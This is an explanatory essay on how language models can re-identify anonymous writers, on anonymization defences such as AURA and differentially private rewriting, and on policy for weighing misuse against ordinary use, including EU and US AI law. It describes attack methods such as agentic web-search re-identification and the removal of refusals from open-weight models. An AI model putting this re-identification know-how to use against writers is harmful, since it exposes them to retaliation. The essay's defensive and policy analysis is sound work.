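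A disguise that protects one post may fail for an account with many posts. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, cite an earlier study of Reddit in which a program's top eight candidates included the true author 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% when it had 16. Those comments were undisguised, but software that rewrites each post separately can leave the same small habits in all of them. Ma and colleagues therefore generate several versions of every post and choose a combination that makes one half of an account's posts look unlike the other half and more like other people's. This suits an organisation about to release an archive better than it suits a blogger, who can't reword posts that other people have already copied.

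Neutral prose also removes a writer's voice. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 reword tweets by 250 people to suit each person's profile. When Claude could see someone's real tweets, AI judges preferred its version to the person's own tweet 49.7% of the time. When it saw only a neutralised copy of those tweets, the figure dropped to 13.0%, even though the copy kept 94.8% of the meaning. A columnist with loyal readers may not accept that loss. The nurse probably would, but a detector might flag her rewritten complaint as machine-written, giving her employer an excuse to ignore it.

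### Changing the details

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduces AURA, a method that changes the identifying details in an interview transcript and leaves the rest alone. It has five steps:

1. A model with web search looks for details that could identify the speaker. It covers eight standard attributes, such as age, location and occupation, and adds anything else that is unusual in this transcript. A model also summarises what a researcher would want to keep.
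2. A model guesses the speaker's attributes from the transcript, rewrites it to prevent those guesses, and tries again. It stops when it can't guess anything more or reaches a set number of rounds.
3. Software compares the result with the original and marks every passage that changed. Everything else goes back to the speaker's own words.
4. A model writes several sets of replacements for the marked passages.
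5. One model attacks each version, and another estimates how much useful information it has lost. AURA sets aside versions that are still too specific and picks the one that reveals least about the speaker. It considers lost information only to break a tie.

AURA might change "the lifeboats" in the nurse's post to "another emergency service" and the roof to "building work". But "whilst" and "three!" could easily remain, because AURA targets facts about the speaker. It therefore protects her better against a stranger searching for those facts online than against a manager who can compare the post with her emails.

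The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews that they had linked to a person or a small group. Three models with web search tried to identify the speakers from the altered transcripts. To measure how useful the transcripts remained, the researchers paired facts about each speaker with things the speaker had said and checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

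| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard removal of names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier model-based anonymizer | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes only | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, with details found by search | 0–7 | 72–76% |

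The ranges mostly reflect differences between the three attacking models. Detailed instructions protected privacy less than short ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve, and the model preserved too much.

AURA's advantage in privacy comes mostly from its first step, which uses a search to find the risky details. When AURA used only the eight standard attributes instead, and the same underlying model as the earlier anonymizer, attackers identified about 11 people on average with either method, although AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful information. Adding the search reduced the number identified further. A writer can copy this step by asking a model with web search to identify the author of her draft, then changing whatever it relied on. If the model is hosted, though, the company that runs it will see the draft.

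Seven out of 53 is still about one person in eight, and AURA offers no guarantee. The attacks used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Anyone who kept a copy of a published transcript can try again with a better model.

### Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

Differentially private rewriting promises to limit what any attacker can learn, including one with a future model. In a common version, software replaces each token with one drawn at random, favouring those that fit the sentence. It sets the probabilities so that, for any two possible originals *x* and *x′* and any replacement *y*,

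P(*y* given *x*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*y* given *x′*)

The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how far seeing the replacement can shift the odds between two possible originals, whatever else the attacker knows. If ε is 0.1, the odds can rise by at most about 11%. If ε is 10, they can rise 22,000-fold. The limits for separate tokens multiply across a text. A small ε therefore gives a strong privacy guarantee, but it also makes the choice of words nearly random.

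The AURA paper tested a method of this kind on the 53 interviews, with budgets from 10 to 140 per token. At 10, the attackers identified nobody, but none of the useful information survived. At 140, they identified between 4 and 10 people, and 59% of the information survived. With AURA, they identified fewer people than at 140, and more of the information survived. Even a budget of 10 allows the odds for each token to change 22,000-fold, so that setting, the strictest, probably protected people more by damaging the text than through its formal guarantee.

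Khan and colleagues found a similar drawback in a method that adds randomness to a model's paraphrase. At a budget of 25, the classifier's score on the ten bloggers fell from 66 to 7, but perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, rose from 41 to about 8,770, which is typical of near-gibberish. Relaxing the guarantee by raising the budget to 100 made the bloggers recognisable again, with a score of 58, but the text still wasn't fluent, with a perplexity of 928.

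Rewriting only the risky words preserves much more of a text's usefulness. In a test on hospital admission notes, *DP-IPI* (2026) applied differential privacy only to details that might indirectly identify a patient, and the notes stayed about as useful as before. However, the formal privacy guarantee covers only the words the software replaced, so a detail it misses gets no protection.

### Hiding the account from a chatbot's maker

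Some services pass a user's messages to a chatbot without the user's name or internet address. The AI company can still read the messages. From the messages alone, Pham and colleagues re-identified at least half of the former customers who used coding agents and up to about a tenth of ordinary users.

The researchers also tried three defences. The first made every message more formal and favoured active sentences. The second, adapted from an existing anonymising service, replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, odd capitals and catchphrases. The third added text to the end of each conversation, meant to make the matching software treat the conversation as being about a different, random subject. None substantially reduced the number of people re-identified.

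A person counts as re-identified if the company links even one of their conversations, so a defence has to work nearly every time. If someone has 20 conversations and the company has a 5% chance of linking each one, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance of linking at least one. A defence that halved the chance for each conversation would only lower this to 40%. The first two defences also left the subject of the conversation intact, and the matching relied heavily on subject.

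Even without a name, the company could group anonymous conversations that probably came from the same person, and a single revealing message would then expose the whole group. The third defence disrupted this grouping the most, but a company could get round it by looking for the added text.

The attack did worse when the company's identified conversations were older. Someone who switches to an anonymous service may therefore become harder to recognise over time, especially if they stop discussing the same project. Some encryption methods and secure hardware prevent the company from reading messages at all, but Pham and colleagues consider them too expensive for normal use or limited to certain models and providers. If a model on the user's own computer is good enough for the task, the user can avoid sending messages to the company.

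### Measures that depend on other people

Websites could slow down attacks that compare one person with tens of thousands of candidates by limiting how many profiles or posts one visitor can download. These limits wouldn't stop somebody from pasting a single post into a chatbot and asking who wrote it, and they come too late for writing that models have already learned from. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models, although it might keep them out of future ones. They also suggest that developers train models to refuse requests to identify an author more often, but anyone with an open-weight model could remove the refusals.

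Before organisations publish interviews or conversations, they can test the text against several attacking models and warn participants that some risk will remain, as *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* recommends. Metadata published with the text can also help link one person's conversations. Pham and colleagues could tell which conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, probably came from the same user because the collection includes a scrambled version of each internet address and some browser details. Without these, an outsider would have to group the conversations from the text alone, which is possible but much less reliable. A university could also show the full transcripts only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

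Data-protection law can apply even when a text contains no names. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, and whether someone counts as identifiable depends partly on the cost, time and technology needed to identify them. A transcript that was legally anonymous when an investigator needed weeks to identify the speaker may therefore lose that status once a model can do it for a few dollars.

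A guess about who wrote a post is also personal data about the person named, even if it is wrong, and that person can ask the organisation holding the guess to correct it. But the regulation exempts purely personal activity, which may cover a neighbour who unmasks someone out of curiosity and tells nobody. An employer would normally need a lawful basis for trying to identify the nurse and would have to tell staff how it uses their data, but she might never find out if it ignored both duties.

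## How should misuse be weighed against ordinary use?

An employer trying to unmask a nurse and a historian trying to attribute an old pamphlet may give a model the same request. Training the model to refuse protects the nurse but also denies the historian help. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the misuse-use trade-off, because nearly every measure that stops bad uses of a technology also hinders good ones. The paper counts only intentional harm as misuse, so its framework excludes a chatbot that accidentally gives a voter the wrong deadline.

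### Where to intervene

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain" in which someone gains the ability to cause harm, misuses it and hurts people, and society then responds. The ability usually requires a model plus other things, such as laboratory materials or social media accounts. Governments and companies can restrict the ability, limit the damage, or punish the culprit and change the rules afterwards.

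In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them they were machine-written. Partly in response, the federal government added tests to its comment website that keep out automated submissions. The tests took honest commenters a few seconds and did not affect GPT-2's other users.

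Late measures like this are usually better targeted, because by then the authorities can see what someone wrote and what they did with it, while a developer often sees only an ambiguous request. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting what a model can do mainly when later measures would not work well enough, the potential harm is large and the restriction would barely affect ordinary users.

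*Protecting society from AI misuse* contrasts chemical attacks with email fraud. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 on a 2015 laptop. Nobody can reverse a chemical attack, so the paper supports limiting access to such programs, though it suggests that controls on materials and on companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more. The 2025 version, by Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, adds the screening of orders for synthetic DNA to these controls. With email fraud, developers can hardly tell a scam from a marketing message, so better inbox filters may do more good than restrictions on the model.

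### A formula for the trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

value ratio = (misuses / uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average benefit of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it. (The paper's verbal definition of targetedness turns the ratio upside down, but its formula is the right way up.)

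In the earlier example of a biology classifier, 20 of two million questions were harmful. If the classifier catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, it blocks 19 harmful questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Assuming that blocking a question removes all the harm or benefit of answering it, blocking is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does at least about 5,300 times as much harm as a harmless answer does good.

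If a harmless answer is worth $5 to a biologist, the classifier is worth using only when the expected cost of a harmful answer exceeds about $26,000. If a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion epidemic, its expected cost is $1 million, well above that threshold. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected cost is $1,000 and the classifier isn't worth using. Sending blocked questions to a weaker model could lower the threshold to about $5,300, if that model kept 80% of the benefit and none of the danger, but that is still more than $1,000.

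So the formula shows which facts matter, but the answer here depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

### How likely is the misuse?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, AIES 2024) breaks the probability of misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a model can do the harmful thing even once. Performance is how well, cheaply and reliably it does so compared with the alternatives. Observed use is whether anyone uses a model this way in practice, and if so who, how often and for what.

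Evidence at each stage can mislead. Testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may have asked badly. Researchers can't ethically give real propagandists a new model to see what they do with it, and people who misuse models hide it. Predictions also go wrong. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection.

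There is evidence about synthetic misinformation at all three stages. In a 2023 field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, 7,132 American state legislators received letters written by people or by a model, and answered the model's letters only slightly less often. AI companies have since caught real misinformation operations, most of which reached few people.

Models do very well on written tests of dangerous know-how, but the one large laboratory trial found no clear effect on novices. Police have found that some attackers consulted chatbots, but have not shown that the chatbots made a difference.

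There is strong evidence that models can identify authors from their writing, but little evidence of people using them this way. Most reported successes come from researchers and from writers who tested models on themselves. The small number of observed cases is not very reassuring, because an employer can paste an anonymous complaint into a chatbot in seconds and has no reason to tell anyone.

### The three risks side by side

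| | Synthetic misinformation | Dangerous know-how | Author identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually small per message; could matter in a close election | Up to mass death | Dismissal, prison or violence for one writer |
| Reversibility | Partial, because corrections help and persuasion fades | None for the dead | None once the wrong person knows the name |
| Ease of detection | Often possible, because campaigns publish their text | Difficult before an attack | Very difficult |
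| Ordinary users whom a restriction would hinder | Almost anyone who writes | Scientists, students, some patients | Historians, editors, fraud investigators |

Measures taken after the text is written, such as removing fake accounts and publishing corrections, are mostly the better response to misinformation, because a filter on persuasive writing would block tenants' associations as well as forgers. Private conversations with a persuasive chatbot are an exception, since nobody else sees the claims in time to correct them.

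The case for restricting dangerous know-how is much stronger. A vaccine or a stockpile of masks can limit an epidemic, but punishing the person who started it can't bring back the people it killed.

Models rarely refuse to identify authors, even though author identification also meets Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for a restriction fairly well. Once an employer learns an anonymous author's name, nobody can undo the disclosure, and few people need a chatbot to name a living private person. A developer could train a model to refuse such requests and still discuss who wrote the Federalist Papers. The refusals would be imperfect, because a model can't check whether an author has consented, and they would not remove its underlying sensitivity to style. But they would interfere less with ordinary use than the biology classifiers on Fable 5 do.

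### When one remedy undoes another

Rewriting a text with a model partly hides the author but also makes the text look machine-made. Desai and colleagues gave six leading closed models human texts that another model had rewritten or polished, and the six models classified them as AI-written 77% to 81% of the time. If a conference bans AI-written reviews, a reviewer who uses a model to stay anonymous may therefore appear to have cheated.

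The same models correctly classified the ideas in those texts as human 96% to 99% of the time. A regulator who receives a nurse's rewritten complaint could use a detector to check the ideas as well as the prose, but it would be better to ignore both results and check the staffing records.

Identity checks meant to prevent misuse can also expose people who have good reason to write anonymously. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers check users against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, and that they make generated text traceable to its user by police with a warrant. They also mention requiring identification or a small fee for social media accounts. A monthly fee of $5 per account would cost an operator with 1,000 fake accounts $5,000 a month, but a payment card usually carries a name, so a dissident with one account would lose her anonymity. Logs linking text to users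 can also leak, or a government can demand them.

Goldstein and Sastry point out that developers don't have to monitor all users in the same way. A developer could require identification for help with advanced virology but not for help with a letter. This would protect most anonymous users, but not a virologist who wants to report her own laboratory anonymously.

Some people would like to use language models to identify propagandists. The same technique exposes dissidents, and it probably works better on them, because models recognise people who have published a lot and propagandists can post generated text instead of their own writing. Investigators can learn more from the behaviour of the accounts that post the propaganda, or from the AI company's records if it hosted the model that generated the text. Neither method requires a tool that unmasks any writer on request.

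### Whether to publish an attack

A paper that warns potential victims of misuse can also instruct attackers. Anderljung and Hazell think that researchers should sometimes withhold a discovery and that governments might impose secrecy orders on patents in extreme cases. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maker first and publish after the maker fixes it. That doesn't work when nobody can fix the flaw, as with a weakness in the human immune system or in millions of old blog posts.

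Desai and colleagues published their instructions for identifying authors but no text or names from the ICML reviews. The instructions help attackers, because models named more authors with them than with a one-line question. But anyone could already ask a chatbot who wrote something, and the paper gave writers a way to estimate their own risk, so publication seems justified. The same argument would not justify publishing a working protocol for a pathogen, because warning people of the danger takes far less detail than carrying out an attack.

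Anderljung and Hazell argue that detection works best when people don't know how it works, just as drivers slow down only for speed cameras they know about. But a student can't contest an accusation based on a detector that nobody outside the company may examine. A company could keep the workings secret and still let independent researchers measure the error rates. Goldstein and Sastry favour outside testing of models for similar reasons, and worry that confidentiality agreements may keep testers from speaking publicly about what they find.

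### Open models, restriction and time to adapt

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make one of the clearest cases for restriction. They argue that advanced models could soon help terrorists attack power grids or release new pathogens, that some terrorists will try, that existing defences can't reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill millions. They conclude that dangerous models must not spread, and they propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models.

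Supporters of open models reply that such controls would be draconian and would fail anyway. They also value openness because it lets scientists ask questions without a company's permission, outsiders look for flaws, and users keep their drafts on their own computers. Anderljung and Hazell, who support some restrictions, concede that society will understand the best models less well if academics lose access to them.

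In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that permanent restriction would become more invasive and less effective. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper, and a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a plot of land. But she also tells supporters of open models that the weaknesses of restriction don't solve the problem, because the attacks they expect nobody to prevent would still happen.

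Toner calls the delay before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and proposes using it to screen DNA orders, monitor disease, stockpile protective equipment and strengthen computer security. She supports short delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer, but admits that it may still be too short. Recent estimates put open models about three to ten months behind closed ones, which is enough time for a government to buy masks but not to develop a universal flu vaccine.

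The delay before open-weight models catch up gives anonymous writers less help. The one open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested on identifying authors was far worse at it than Fable 5.2. A writer can use the delay to change how she posts, but next year an open model may be able to identify her from older posts, which she can't change.

### What the law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk, including open-weight models, must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks that its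 signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could cover large-scale persuasion and deception by a model. Author identification isn't on the list, but a developer might have to consider it as a threat to fundamental rights.

American state laws are narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, with New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, and a similar Illinois law. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California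 and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts unless the information is already publicly available in a similar form, which is a rough test of uplift. The law doesn't specify which answers developers should block. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies the law with a cursory document that has little detail about its practices. Illinois also requires independent audits, but Bullock expects auditors to compete to be undemanding because developers choose and pay them.

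| Law or policy | Synthetic misinformation | Dangerous know-how | Author identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Not named |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Only at catastrophic scale | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Mainly hacking | No |

The voluntary federal order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government can still act abruptly under older laws. Its export controls on Fable 5 in June barred only foreign nationals, but in practice Anthropic had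 to withdraw the model from everyone.

Congress has discussed replacing this patchwork. A bipartisan House draft from June would turn much of the state approach into federal law, license the auditors and suspend state laws on model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, and it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had passed neither by the November elections.

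None of the American laws or drafts treats the unmasking of a writer as a harm that developers must prevent, and the exposure of one dissident can't meet a threshold of 50 casualties. Data-protection law may restrain the person who uses a model to identify a writer, but it is a poor substitute for a duty on the company that trained the model. California and Illinois require large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously within the company. But the company has its employees' old emails and may own one of the models best able to identify the writer of a report.
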